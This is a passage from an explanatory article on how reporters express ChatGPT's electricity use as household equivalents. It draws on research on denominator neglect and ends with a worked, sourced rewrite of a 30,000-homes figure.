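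Medical research suggests that readers can overlook group sizes. The review *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes participants who learned that 5 of 100 treated patients died, compared with 80 of 800 untreated ones. The treatment halved the risk, from 10% to 5%. Among participants with low numeracy, 71% overestimated the benefit, apparently because they compared 5 with 80 and ignored the group sizes. The reviewers call this denominator neglect. A reader of "30,000 homes" is even less likely to judge the figure correctly, because the sentence usually omits the 700 million users.

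None of these researchers tested household equivalents for AI, so the evidence for how people read them is indirect. But two writers' reactions show that people can judge similar household figures very differently. Business Insider wrote "That's a lot" about 17,000 homes, which is only about a quarter more than the 13,700 homes in MIT Technology Review's combined figures for ChatGPT's text and images. Masley called those combined figures "incredibly small", less than the town of Lexington, Massachusetts.

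### The claim, rewritten

A household equivalent can stay in an article if the reader can redo the division. That takes five pieces of information:

- the service, and whose queries the total covers
- the period
- the statistic, meaning whether the energy figure is a mean or a median
- the boundary, including any part of it the company has not disclosed
- the denominator, with its country and its kilowatt-hours

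For a headline, "ChatGPT's answers worldwide use about as much electricity as 30,000 US homes, by OpenAI's figures" names the service and the source and gives the homes a country. The paragraph below it could read:

In July 2025, ChatGPT was using electricity at a rate of roughly 310 GWh a year to answer messages from users worldwide. This estimate multiplies OpenAI's count of 2.5 billion messages a day by 0.34 Wh, the figure its chief executive gave for an "average query". He did not explain whether that is a mean over all queries, or whether it includes cooling, idle servers or training. At 10,500 kWh per home, 310 GWh is the yearly electricity use of about 30,000 average US homes. Other published estimates for similar services would give 21,000 to 36,500 homes. Spread over ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, 310 GWh is about 0.44 kWh per person per year.
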